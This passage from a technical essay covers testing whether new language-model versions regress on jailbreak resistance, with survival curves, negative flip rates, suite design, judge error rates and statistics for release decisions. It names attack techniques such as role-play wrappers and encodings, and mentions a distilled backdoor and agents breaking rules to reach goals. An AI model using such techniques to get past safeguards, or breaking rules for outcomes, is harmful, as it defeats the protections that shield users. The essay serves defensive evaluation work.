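To estimate how long jailbreak vulnerabilities last, researchers would need access to old model versions, with the exact date of each and a record of its base model, safety data and classifiers. When someone discovers a new attack, researchers could run it on earlier versions to find out when the weakness first appeared. These tests would take the place of the commit history used to date software vulnerabilities. Where developers have withdrawn the old versions, researchers cannot determine when the weakness began.

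To measure how long jailbreaks last, researchers would have to test each attack on every model version with the same number of attempts, the same judge and the same cutoff. They would have to keep testing attacks that had stopped working, because some would start working again. They would also have to measure the lifetimes of exact prompts and techniques separately, and search equally hard for each technique on every version.

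The analysis would have to include attacks that still work when the study ends. The Kaplan–Meier method, which Ablon and Bogart used, does this by multiplying the survival rates of successive steps:

S(n) = (1 − d₁/m₁) × (1 − d₂/m₂) × … × (1 − dₙ/mₙ)

Here mᵢ is the number of still-working attacks that researchers can test at release i, and dᵢ is the number of those that stop working at that release. Suppose 100 attacks work on a model and 30 fail on its successor. Of the 70 that remain, researchers can't test 10 on the third version, perhaps because it no longer accepts the same kind of input. Of the other 60, 15 fail. The estimated share that survives both releases is 0.70 × 0.75, or about 53%. Averaging only the 45 attacks that stopped working would give a lifetime of 1.3 releases, even though more than half of the attacks probably outlast two.

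Existing studies provide only parts of such a curve. Prompts tuned to one model seem to carry over much less often than general-purpose ones, so researchers would need a separate curve for each kind of attack, and enough attacks of each kind to follow over several releases.

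## Regression testing for software and for machine learning

A survival curve for jailbreaks would require rerunning old attacks on every new release. Software developers already do something similar, called regression testing. After changing a program, they check that they haven't broken anything by rerunning tests that the earlier version passed. A test for the flaw that OpenSSH's developers fixed in 2006 might have caught its return in 2020, although the flaw depends on exact timing and so is hard to test for.

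The simplest policy is to rerun every test after every change, but test suites grow along with the software. *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1997) puts regression testing at up to half the cost of software maintenance. According to a survey by Lou et al., Google runs more than 100 million tests a day, and its engineers have seen testing time grow quadratically. *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation* (Yoo and Harman, 2010) divides the research on reducing this cost into three problems: which tests to rerun after a particular change, what order to run them in, and which to remove permanently.

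### Which tests to rerun

A test selection method is safe if it picks every existing test that can expose a fault in the changed program. Rothermel and Harrold's method does this by comparing the old and new code. While testing the original program, the developer records which steps each test passes through. The method then traces both programs from the start and, wherever they first differ along a path, selects every test that reached that point.

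Their example is a small program that averages the numbers in a file. One test supplies an empty file, one a negative number (which should produce an error) and one the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Only the test with the negative number reaches the statement that reports the error, so a programmer who changes that statement has to rerun only that test. A change to the final calculation affects the other two tests but not this one, because the program stops at the error before it reaches the calculation.

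The omitted tests run the same code as before, so they should give the same results. This guarantee holds only if the program behaves the same way on every run, the old version passed the tests, and the tests still specify the right outputs. Even then, a fault that no existing test can expose will go unnoticed.

### Which tests to run first and which to drop

A developer who may have to stop early should start with the tests most likely to reveal a fault. The usual measure of a good order is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD:

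APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + TF₂ + … + TFₘ)/(nm) + 1/(2n)

Here n is the number of tests, m is the number of faults they reveal, and TFᵢ is the position of the first test that reveals fault i. Suppose a suite has five tests, A to E. Test B reveals fault 2, D reveals faults 1 and 2, and E reveals fault 3. In alphabetical order, the three faults appear at positions 4, 2 and 5, so APFD is 1 − 11/15 + 1/10, or 0.37. In the order D, E, B, A, C, they appear at positions 1, 1 and 2, and APFD rises to 0.83. The highest possible value with five tests is 0.9, which occurs when the first test reveals every fault.

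A developer can calculate APFD only after finding the faults, so it is useful mainly for comparing ordering methods on old versions. For a new version, the developer has to order the tests by something known beforehand, such as which tests failed recently. APFD also treats all faults as equally serious and all tests as equally expensive, but in safety testing, help with a weapon matters far more than a rude answer, and a long agent task costs far more to run than a single question.

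To drop tests, developers look for the smallest set that still meets every requirement, such as running each branch of the code at least once. This problem is NP-complete, so they use shortcuts. A common one repeatedly picks the test that meets the most remaining requirements. In an example that Yoo and Harman reproduce, it starts with a test that meets three of six requirements and then adds three other tests. Those three meet all six requirements on their own, so the first test was unnecessary.

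Dropping jailbreak tests is riskier. Two prompts that use the same technique may look redundant on one model, but the twin experiment showed that a new pretraining run can change which of them works. A dropped prompt may be the only one using its technique that would have broken the next model.

### When test results mislead

A test needs a way to decide whether the output is right. The developer of the averaging program can write down the correct answer in advance, but for many other programs nobody can, which software researchers call the oracle problem. A chatbot can refuse a request in many ways, so a safety test relies on a judge to assess the response, and the choice of judge can change the result.

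Even when a program scores a test, the scoring rules can greatly affect the result. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's models followed precise instructions about their answers. Under strict scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol did 3.9 percentage points worse than GPT-5.5. When the scoring program ignored superficial differences in format, the drop was only 0.04 points.

The correct response to a test prompt can also change. When Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier in August, some requests that the system should have blocked in July became acceptable. A tester who kept the old expected results would count correct responses as regressions. Yoo and Harman call tests with outdated expected results obsolete.

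A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others although nothing has changed. In 2016, John Micco of Google reported that almost 16% of the company's tests were flaky to some degree. Flaky tests were involved in 84% of the cases where a passing test began to fail.

With language models, almost every test is somewhat flaky. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. The paper suggests that an unannounced change at the provider may be the cause, but ordinary variation between responses could explain the failure equally well. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of small open models in which asking each question only once missed 42% of the questions whose success rate had changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those whose rate had not.

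A fixed suite also tends to find fewer new faults over time, because developers fix the ones it reveals and the faults that remain are ones it can't detect. The software testing author Boris Beizer called this the pesticide paradox, after insects that survive repeated spraying. Model developers may also train on the tests, or on close copies, so that a new version passes without having improved in general.

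Xu and Wu found a related problem when they looked for questions that could distinguish recent models. They counted a question as useful if at least one of three models answered it correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. In several widely used benchmarks, only 7% to 27% of the questions qualified. A regression suite needs a steady supply of new tests, but it should still keep those that every recent version has passed, since they can show that an old failure has returned.

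### Why safe selection fails for models

Almost every prompt passes through the same layers of a language model, and further training can change nearly all the weights in those layers. Even a model like DeepSeek-V4, which uses only some parts of the network for each token, has parts that process every token. Each test therefore uses weights that have changed, and a safe selection method would have to select the whole suite. Training only a small LoRA addition doesn't avoid this, because the addition also affects every prompt.

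Developers can't use the subject of the training data to decide which tests to skip either, since training on harmless instructions can weaken refusals. A developer who has only trained a model to write better code still needs to run the tests on biological weapons. Customers who use a model through a company's service know even less about what has changed. Yoo and Harman describe the same difficulty with software components from outside suppliers.

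*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes keeping a compact, fixed suite and rerunning all of it whenever the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change. The suite compares new outputs with earlier ones to look for problems such as weakened refusals, without requiring identical text.

Developers can still do something like test selection for the parts around the model. If a developer changes only an external classifier, they can run the new classifier on stored conversations instead of regenerating the main model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, which takes much less compute. This works for replaying known attacks but not for adaptive search, because an attacker would change their prompts in response to the new classifier.

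### Counting regressions prompt by prompt

In machine learning, a negative flip is an input that the old model handled correctly but the new one does not. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defined the negative flip rate as the fraction of tested inputs that are negative flips.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 harmful prompts on two versions of a model. The old version fails on 100 of them, the new one fails on 80, and both fail on 55.

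| | New version handles it | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version handled it** | 875 | 25 |
| **Old version failed** | 45 | 55 |

The total improved by 20, but 25 prompts regressed, for a negative flip rate of 2.5%. The totals alone are consistent with any number of regressions from 0 to 80.

To compare updates with different error rates, Yan and colleagues divide the negative flip rate by the rate to expect if the two models' errors were unrelated:

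relative rate = negative flip rate / [(1 − old error rate) × new error rate]

If the two versions' errors in the example were unrelated, the negative flip rate would be 0.9 × 0.08, or 7.2%. The actual rate is 2.5%, about 35% of that, so the two versions still share many errors.

Negative flips occur even when a developer makes no deliberate change. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If each was right on half of those images, replacing one classifier with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of all images without changing accuracy. The different pretraining runs in the twin experiment had a similar effect on jailbreaks.

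### Regressions in language models

In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) tested how well five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models identified toxic comments in two collections, using four wordings of the instructions. They treated every pair of an older and a newer model as an update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the cases. In 87.9% of the cases where it rose, the newer model still got at least one previously correct answer wrong. Across all updates, 10.9% of individual answers regressed.

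The regressions were also concentrated in certain kinds of input. Toxic discussions made up 42.5% of one collection but 90% of its regressions. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend testing groups of similar inputs, since so many individual answers change. Grouping jailbreak prompts by technique makes sense too. But a group's average can hide one prompt that reliably produces dangerous help, so safety testers also need results for individual prompts.

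Xu and Wu showed that prompt-by-prompt results are practical if you can repeat each prompt enough times. They put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 50 times each, for 135,000 responses in total. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant.

| Update and test | Change in average score | Questions improved | Questions regressed |
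|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every comparison they made showed both improvements and regressions. When they shuffled the responses between models to imitate an update with no real effect, their method typically found no changes, so chance can't explain these results.

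None of these tests measures safety. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) comes closer, with 40 scenarios in which an agent might break rules to achieve a result. Its measure of misconduct fell in five of nine successor models and rose in four. With so few scenarios, small changes may be noise, but these mixed results resemble the jailbreak results for successive GPT, Claude and Qwen models.

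### Can a tester predict which prompts will regress?

A reliable way to predict regressions would partly make up for the lack of safe selection. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, searched for such a method across five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On a difficult multiple-choice test, the new models got wrong 24.7% to 29.3% of the questions that the old models had answered correctly. These rates are higher than Yan and colleagues' measure would give, because the denominator includes only the questions the old model answered correctly. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since the old models were right less than half the time.

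The new model's confidence in its answer was the best signal on that test. Given one regressed question and one that hadn't regressed, low confidence identified the regressed one 82% to 85% of the time. On a harder mathematics test, that rate fell to between 57% and 68%, and other signals, such as how far the two models' predictions diverged, sometimes worked better. No signal was best for every task and update.

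The tester has to run the new model on a question before measuring its confidence, so confidence measurements can't replace running the whole suite. They might help the tester decide which prompts to repeat, but even that is uncertain for jailbreaks, because Sheng and Lu measured right and wrong answers, and a model may comply with a harmful request as confidently as it refuses one.

### Training a new model not to regress

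Since testers can't easily predict regressions, some researchers try to prevent them during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarizes an early formulation by Xie and colleagues, in which the goal is to train the best model whose negative flip rate doesn't exceed a set maximum. In practice, they approximated this limit by adding distillation from the old model to ordinary training.

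Yan and colleagues' version, focal distillation, puts extra weight on examples that the old model got right. It adds this term to the usual training loss:

Σ [α + β × c(x)] × D(x)

Here D(x) is the distance between the two models' outputs on example x, and c(x) is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty for departing from a correct answer is six times the penalty for departing from a wrong one. Yan and colleagues also tried ensembles that average the outputs of 16 networks on each image. Averaging cancels some of the chance differences between training runs, but it requires running all 16 networks.

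*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) deals with classifiers that have to learn new categories. Its method gives the new categories an artificial advantage during training, which forces the network to recognize the old ones by a wider margin. To keep accuracy on the new categories from falling, the method also distills from a second new model trained in the ordinary way, so the developer has to train the new model twice.

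*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), an Apple project on language models, trained a small adapter for each task on top of the new model. When the adapted model predicts the correct next token, training pulls it toward the ordinary new model, and otherwise toward the old one.

| Method and update | Negative flips | New model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation, same network retrained | 6.4% → 2.4% | 30.3% → 30.5% |
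| Focal distillation, larger network and more data | 3.6% → 2.4% | 23.8% → 27.9% |
| Ensembles of 16, same network retrained | 6.4% → 1.7% | 30.3% → 26.0% |
| Margin preservation, new image categories | 9.2% → 6.1% | 32.9% → 32.8% |
| MUSCLE, Llama 1 to 2, choosing a sentence ending | 10.3% → 6.1% | 27.1% → 20.5% |
| MUSCLE, Phi 1 to 1.5, school mathematics | 2.0% → 2.0% | 70.0% → 73.0% |

Preventing regressions does little harm to overall performance when the old and new models are similar, but making a much better model copy the old one can limit its improvement. When the new model had a larger network and more training data, focal distillation reduced negative flips by about 1.1 points but increased errors by about 4 points, a tradeoff few developers would accept. MUSCLE likewise made Phi 1.5 worse at mathematics and prevented almost no negative flips, because Phi 1 had hardly any correct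 answers to preserve.

MUSCLE's best result, a 40% cut in negative flips for Llama, is also due in large part to higher accuracy, because a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to regress. By Yan and colleagues' relative measure, the rate fell from about 52% to 41%, or by roughly a fifth.

A developer can also keep the old model running and send it the requests on which the new one seems most likely to regress. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests in three cases and found a clear gain, of 1.8 points, in only one. In the other two, the requests that the old model answered worse offset or slightly outweighed the regressions it fixed.

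These researchers tested their methods on ordinary tasks, such as labeling images and answering questions, so we don't know how well the methods would preserve refusals. A specific danger for safety is that a method that keeps the old model's good behavior may also keep its weaknesses. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that MUSCLE could pass on the old model's biases. Distilling from the old model's probabilities is also how the backdoor planted by Mansurov and colleagues reached a student model.

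A developer might try to avoid this by copying the old model only on prompts that it handled safely, but Yan and colleagues' results suggest that this would be much less effective. When they applied distillation only to images that the old classifier had labeled correctly, the negative flip rate fell only from 6.4% to 5.3%. The best results came from copying the old model on every image, including the ones it got wrong.

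## What a safety regression suite must contain

No training method yet prevents a new model from losing some of its predecessor's refusals, so developers have to test for these losses. A safety regression suite is a maintained set of tests that a developer runs on every new version. Most of the tests come from failures that red teamers, outside researchers or automated searches found in earlier versions. The next team needs the prompts that once worked, along with a record of what each one did, under what conditions, and how it was fixed.

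### What one entry records

An invented entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm category | Cyberattack |
| Attack technique | Role-play, combined with an encoding |
| Version and settings | Release of 3 March, high reasoning effort, classifiers on, 7 successes in 20 attempts |
| Expected behavior | Refuse, under version 6 of the cyber rules |
| Severity | Medium, as of March |
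| Repair | 400 refusals added to the fine-tuning data, classifier unchanged |

Harm and technique need separate fields because one technique can serve many harmful aims. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) also separates them. (MLCommons is an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks.) The benchmark classifies each attack by its dominant mechanism, using a list of 17, which makes it easy to count the techniques a test set covers. But many real attacks combine techniques. The 67 components in FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* allow more than 100 million valid combinations. An entry should therefore list the attack's components as well as its main mechanism, so that a tester can later find out which components still work.

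Test settings matter because changing them can hide a failure that hasn't been fixed. FAR.AI ran models at high reasoning effort because more reasoning generally makes them harder to jailbreak. A weakness found at low effort may therefore not show up at high effort. The limit on response length can also distort results. In one test in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), 21 of 100 replies to harmless requests ran into the limit. Counting those as refusals would have raised the model's false-refusal rate from 5% to 26%.

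For many requests, a test entry must describe the expected behavior more precisely than "refuse." Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups. Its classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that security professionals also do, such as developing exploits. They should allow plainly benign requests. The fourth group is low-risk work, much of which they still block as a safety margin. Neither a single block nor a single answer is a failure for this group, so the entry must give an expected block rate. Anthropic plans to block high-risk work only until it can better identify legitimate users, so an entry must also name the version of the rules it relies on.

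Maple and colleagues make such rule changes easier to handle. Annotators give each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. The rules for converting these scores into a verdict are in a separate document. A developer who stores both scores can therefore recalculate old verdicts under new rules without judging the responses again.

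Each severity rating also needs a date, because severity can change. Anthropic's draft scale, which runs from 0 to 4, rates a jailbreak partly by what it adds to existing tools, and those tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Severity can also rise, for example if the technique leaks. Developers and outsiders may disagree about severity, so an entry could keep both ratings. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI companies listen to reports but dispute their severity and set repair deadlines alone. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which reports jailbreaks to these companies, so this is one side's account.

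The repair field records the steps the next team has to repeat, such as adding the same refusals to the training data for a new base model.

### Three layers of testing

The suite should include three kinds of test for each entry: the exact prompt, new variants of the technique, and an adaptive search that starts from the prompt.

Replaying the exact prompt takes little effort and catches repairs that later training has undone. It also catches old attacks that a developer never dealt with, like the public jailbreak that worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But passing this test is weak evidence that a model is safe. On Gemma 4, stored attacks from other generations succeeded at most 2.8% of the time, while a fresh search succeeded 12.3% of the time. A developer who accepted failures on up to 5% of tests would have passed the model on replay alone.

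Mitra also sent HarmBench's 400 requests to the models with no attack added. Gemma 4 gave harmful answers to 4.6% of them and Gemma 3 to 11.3%. On both models, plain requests got harmful answers more often than jailbreaks stored from other generations did. The difference may not be exact, because the two sets contain different mixes of harm and Mitra ran the plain requests only once per model. Still, a suite made up of old jailbreaks could make a model look safer than it is against plain requests, so every entry should include its harmful request in plain form.

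Variants use the same technique with different wording, harmful requests and supporting components. They are useful only if nobody has trained the model or its classifiers on them. Taking variants from a different public collection may not ensure this. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* found that some prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, recur in two other collections. Once engineers repair the model using a variant it failed on, that variant becomes a known prompt and somebody has to write a replacement.

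To compare versions by adaptive search, the developer has to give each one the same number of attempts and the same attacker model. The score that guides the search should also match the suite's definition of failure. Mitra's search gave partial credit for relevant but harmless answers, and Mitra notes that rewarding only harmful answers might have produced different rates.

Adaptive search is expensive enough that FAR.AI left it out of its leaderboard. A developer can save money by focusing on searches that start from severe entries where the new version resists both the exact prompt and its variants. If a variant succeeds, it already shows that the technique still works. Some searches should still start from scratch, because a new pretraining run can create weak points very unlike the old ones.

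### Harmless requests as controls

A model that refuses everything would pass all of these tests, so the suite also needs a control, usually harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process. The public set XSTest contains 250 such prompts. Scale AI's benchmark *FORTRESS* (2025) tests safeguards against misuse relevant to national security, and the company publishes each model's risk score together with its over-refusal score.

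The opposite error, letting harmful prompts through, is just as easy to miss. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten classifiers of the kind developers place around a model. The Llama Guard versions caught only 4.5–21.8% of harmful prompts. A test using only harmless prompts would have made them look excellent, because they let 97–99% of those through.

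Look-alikes in plain form don't show why a model refused a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues point out that developers can train a system to recognize the jailbreak's wrapper and refuse whatever is inside. To detect this, the suite needs harmless requests inside the same wrapper:

| | Asked plainly | Inside the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Refuse | Refuse |
| **Harmless look-alike** | Answer | Usually answer |

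The last cell includes "usually" because refusing blocks more innocent requests with some wrappers than with others. Hardly anyone adds an optimized string of odd characters to an innocent question, so a model can refuse any prompt that contains one. But many people use role-play for fiction and games, so refusing all role-play would block many innocent requests.

### Languages, images and long conversations

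A suite limited to English text can miss a regression. In Ford and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 resisted text-only attacks slightly better than GPT-4o but resisted attacks with images much less well, so a developer who tested only text prompts would have recorded an improvement.

Languages may differ in a similar way. A study that Young cites found that models handled plain requests more safely in widely used languages but were more vulnerable to deliberate attacks in those languages. Tests in one language are therefore a poor guide to another, so the suite needs plain requests and jailbreaks in each language, along with a judge that can read that language.

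Conversations are harder to replay than single prompts because the attacker's later messages respond to the old model's answers, and the new model will answer differently. For replay, a tester can insert the old answers as if the new model had written them, which keeps the test identical but gives the model a conversation it never had. For adaptive search, an attacker model can continue the conversation, which is more realistic but makes each run different. Conversations are also harder to judge. Huang and colleagues score only the last answer, so they would miss harmful details in earlier ones.

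No suite can include every combination of language, input type, technique and harm, and the number of prompts doesn't show how much of the model's safety behavior they test. *RACC* (2026) proposes measuring this coverage from the model's internal activity. That could help a developer find redundant tests and gaps, but outsiders can't measure coverage this way for a commercial model because they have no access to its internals.

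### Testing the model and the product separately

The developer should run the suite once on the bare model and once on the full product, with its classifiers and fallback models. If the bare model fails and the product passes, any change to the classifiers could expose the weakness. Testing only the bare model misses gaps in the classifiers and failures of the fallback models. The developer should also record which model wrote each response, to distinguish the fallback models' failures from the main model's.

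Outsiders can usually test only the product, and even that can require special access. MLCommons (2026) arranges such access because sending thousands of harmful prompts from an ordinary account would trigger the provider's abuse detection. The tester then has to confirm that the special account has the same classifiers as ordinary accounts, or the results won't describe the product people use.

### A judge with a version number

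A model's score can change when the developer changes the judge, even if the model stays the same. Huang and colleagues tested eight published judging methods on the same 330 responses and found that the methods' accuracy ranged from 29% to 81%. Accuracy is also misleading here. One method reached 78% without detecting a single successful jailbreak, because 257 of the responses were failed jailbreaks and it labeled every response a failure. Developers need to measure how often a judge misses successful jailbreaks separately from how often it labels failed ones as successes.

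The judges in the two big 2026 benchmarks lean in opposite directions:

| | Safe responses marked unsafe | Unsafe responses marked safe |
|---|---|---|
| MLCommons benchmark (Maple and colleagues) | 37.9% | 16.4% |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 2.3% | 23.6% |

Replacing a judge like MLCommons's with one like FAR.AI's would make almost any new model look safer than the last. To avoid this, a developer should give each judge a version number, store every response, and rescore the old and new models' responses whenever the judge changes.

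Published error rates can't be used to correct the results of another test, or even of the same benchmark. If the MLCommons judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of all safe responses, it would have marked at least 37.9% of the benchmark's responses as unsafe. It marked only 18.65%, even under attack. It must therefore wrongly flag safe responses less often in the benchmark than in the sample that people checked, presumably because the benchmark includes more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. So people have to check a sample from each run of the suite.

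A regression suite must also include a check of its judge on each new attack technique. Maple and colleagues calibrated their judge on 859 responses that people had labeled, but they added two attacks after collecting those responses, so no one had checked the judge on those attacks. They also had to drop one attack from the results because the judge couldn't assess it. Nine people labeled the first 40 responses and mostly agreed, but only one person labeled the rest.

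The judge that scores the suite should not be the one that supplies rewards in training. Otherwise the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which would raise its score without making it safer. MLCommons keeps its judge's component models and instructions secret for a similar reason.

### Secret tests and shared tests

A published test can enter training data, and a model that has memorized the right response will pass without being safer. In *GuardNet* (2026), one jailbreak detector scored perfectly on a test that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 prompts it hadn't seen. Memorization probably explains only part of the drop. The unseen prompts came from JailbreakBench, whose requests are written plainly, so a detector that looks for the wording of an attack would find little in them.

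Young's comparison has a similar problem. The best classifier, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, correctly classified 91.0% of public prompts and 33.8% of newly written ones. But most of the new prompts present harmful requests as research or business tasks, so they may just be harder. Since one IBM classifier lost only 6.5 points, difficulty may not explain the whole gap. A very high score on a public test is ambiguous for the same reason. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Amin Karbasi of Cisco suggests that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the test.

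BenchRisk, a method for rating benchmarks, gave 26 of them a median score of 5 out of 100 for how long they stay useful. MLCommons' own safety benchmark, AILuminate, scored 75. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but at least five of its authors also worked on the new jailbreak benchmark, so the comparison deserves some caution.

When tests are private, outsiders can't tell whether they are fair, or whether a developer quietly dropped the ones its new model failed. Secrecy also limits which models can be tested, because sending a prompt to a company's service gives the company a copy. This is one reason Maple and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which they could run without the developer seeing the prompts. The benchmark therefore includes no version of Claude or Gemini.

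MLCommons compromises by publishing the scoring rules, the judge's error rates and the broad types of attack, and letting approved auditors see the rest. So far one of its own member organizations has reviewed the attack code, which is less than an outside audit. A developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its private test file before each release. An auditor who later received the file could confirm that nobody had removed a test.

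Private tests wear out as well, more slowly, so MLCommons keeps prompts in reserve and swaps them in when old ones stop distinguishing between models. To keep scores comparable, it draws on item response theory, which the designers of the SAT also use. A common version of the theory gives the probability that a model withstands a prompt as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's robustness, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose robustness is one unit above the prompt's difficulty withstands it 73% of the time. The formula assumes that a prompt is equally difficult for every model, but in the twin experiment, jailbreak templates often changed places in the ranking from one pretraining run to another. A replacement prompt could thus favor one version by accident.

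### What existing collections lack

Researchers released HarmBench and JailbreakBench in 2024 to make jailbreak studies comparable. HarmBench compares automated attack methods, and JailbreakBench provides a fixed set of requests, a store of attacks and shared settings. Because both are public, a new model's pass may only reflect training on the prompts, though a failure is still informative.

The MLCommons benchmark of October 2026 is more careful. Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 public requests on 12 systems and kept those that at least two systems had answered unsafely. From the requests that most systems handled safely, two reviewers chose 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, or 264 in all. The researchers then sent these to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then inside attacks from published sources. The main result, the resilience gap, is the share of safe responses to plain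 requests minus the share under attack.

On average, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Role-play and template attacks succeeded most often, at 35.7%, while encodings and small changes of wording succeeded 12–15% of the time. For violent crime, the rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, though the lower figure is only three responses out of 192.

Three models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than when asked plainly. One of them, Gemma 4, also gave fewer unsafe responses to Mitra's stored attacks than to plain requests. The researchers can't tell whether these models recognized the attacks, failed to understand them, or gave harmful answers in a form the judge couldn't read. Testing harmless requests inside the same wrappers would help distinguish these explanations. If Gemma 4 answered those normally, that would show it understands the wrappers and doesn't refuse them on sight.

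A more basic problem with using the benchmark as a regression suite is that its results can't be compared over time. The average gap was 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.57 in version 1.0, but the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed in between. The rules also allow only one model per company in each size class, so a model and its direct successor will rarely appear together. Grades are relative to a reference model, so if that model gave unsafe responses 20% of the time, a model that did so 29% of the time would still rate "Good". Keeping a fixed core of tests and rerunning old models alongside new ones would solve most of this.

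| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | MLCommons v1.0 | *AI Security Leaderboard* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | Public | Public | Secret attacks on public requests | New combinations of mostly public techniques |
| **Adaptive search** | Yes, to compare attack methods | Stored results only | No | No |
| **Harmless look-alikes** | No | 100 | No | No |
| **Long conversations** | No | No | No | Scripted follow-ups |
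| **What it tests** | Mostly bare models | Mostly bare models | Bare open-weight models | Full products |

FAR.AI's leaderboard comes closer to regression testing in one respect, because FAR.AI ran the same attacks on successive versions, such as Grok 4.3 and 4.5. But it covers only weapons and cyberattacks. None of the four collections records how developers repaired a weakness. Outsiders usually can't know this, so developers have to supply that part of the suite.

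## How to decide whether a new version passes

A regression suite produces thousands of results, and someone has to decide whether the new version is safe enough to release. Because a model's responses to the same prompt vary, that person first needs to know which results could be due to chance alone.

### How many tries a prompt needs

If a jailbreak prompt succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance that n tries include at least one success is

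1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a prompt succeeds 5% of the time, the chance of detecting the weakness is 5% with one try, 64% with 20 tries and 95% with 59 tries.

The formula also shows that if all n tries are safe, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is roughly 15% after 20 tries, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 tries.

This limit applies to one prompt. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 different jailbreak prompts once each and none of them works. The average success rate for prompts of that kind is probably below 0.3%, but any one of the 1,000 could still work half the time, since a single try would miss it half the time.

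A model's responses to the same prompt can vary enough to change a test result. In an appendix, Angell and colleagues compare the highest and lowest harm scores among ten responses to each prompt. The two scores were the same for most prompts, but for nearly one in five they were the minimum and maximum possible. A tester who collected only one response to such a prompt could have recorded either a complete refusal or a complete failure.

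Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, collected up to five responses per prompt from four small models. Measured success rates rose with the number of responses, mostly between one and about three. Luo and Gowda recommend three as a practical compromise.

Three tries are too few for a release decision, because a jailbreak that works 5% of the time has only a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. The gains from extra tries in Luo and Gowda's study probably level off because frequent failures appear first, leaving the rare ones undetected. The evidence is also thin, since they labeled responses with simple rules and the Gemma model produced only four successful jailbreaks with three responses per prompt. They note that single responses may become more misleading as harmful answers become rarer, so a well-defended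 model needs more tries than a weak one.

More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly flags 2.3% of safe responses, as FAR.AI's judge did, 59 safe responses would produce at least one false alarm about 75% of the time. A person therefore has to check a flagged response before it blocks a release.

### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, the new version repaired 45 failures and introduced 25, so the failure rate fell from 10% to 8%. McNemar's test can show whether chance explains the improvement. It ignores the 930 prompts on which the two versions agree and checks whether the other 70 split more unevenly than coin tosses would:

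χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (45 − 25)² / 70 = 5.7

Here b is the number of repairs and c the number of regressions. If the versions were equally safe, chance would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time. A test that ignored the pairing and compared 10% with 8% would give a probability of about 12%. Using the same prompts for both versions makes the comparison more sensitive without requiring more prompts.

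The test concerns only the totals, so it can't show that any of the 25 regressions is harmless, or even real. With one try per version, a prompt that works half the time on both versions will appear to change half the time. The developer should therefore run the 70 prompts again on both versions and judge each one by the new tries alone, because those prompts were selected for their results on the first tries.

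McNemar's test also treats every prompt as separate evidence, which variants of one technique are not. If a developer trains a model to refuse one kind of role-play, ten prompts that use it may all change together. Suppose the suite contains 100 techniques with ten variants each, and the changes in any two variants of a technique have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the total change is then larger by a factor of

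1 + (m − 1)r = 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5

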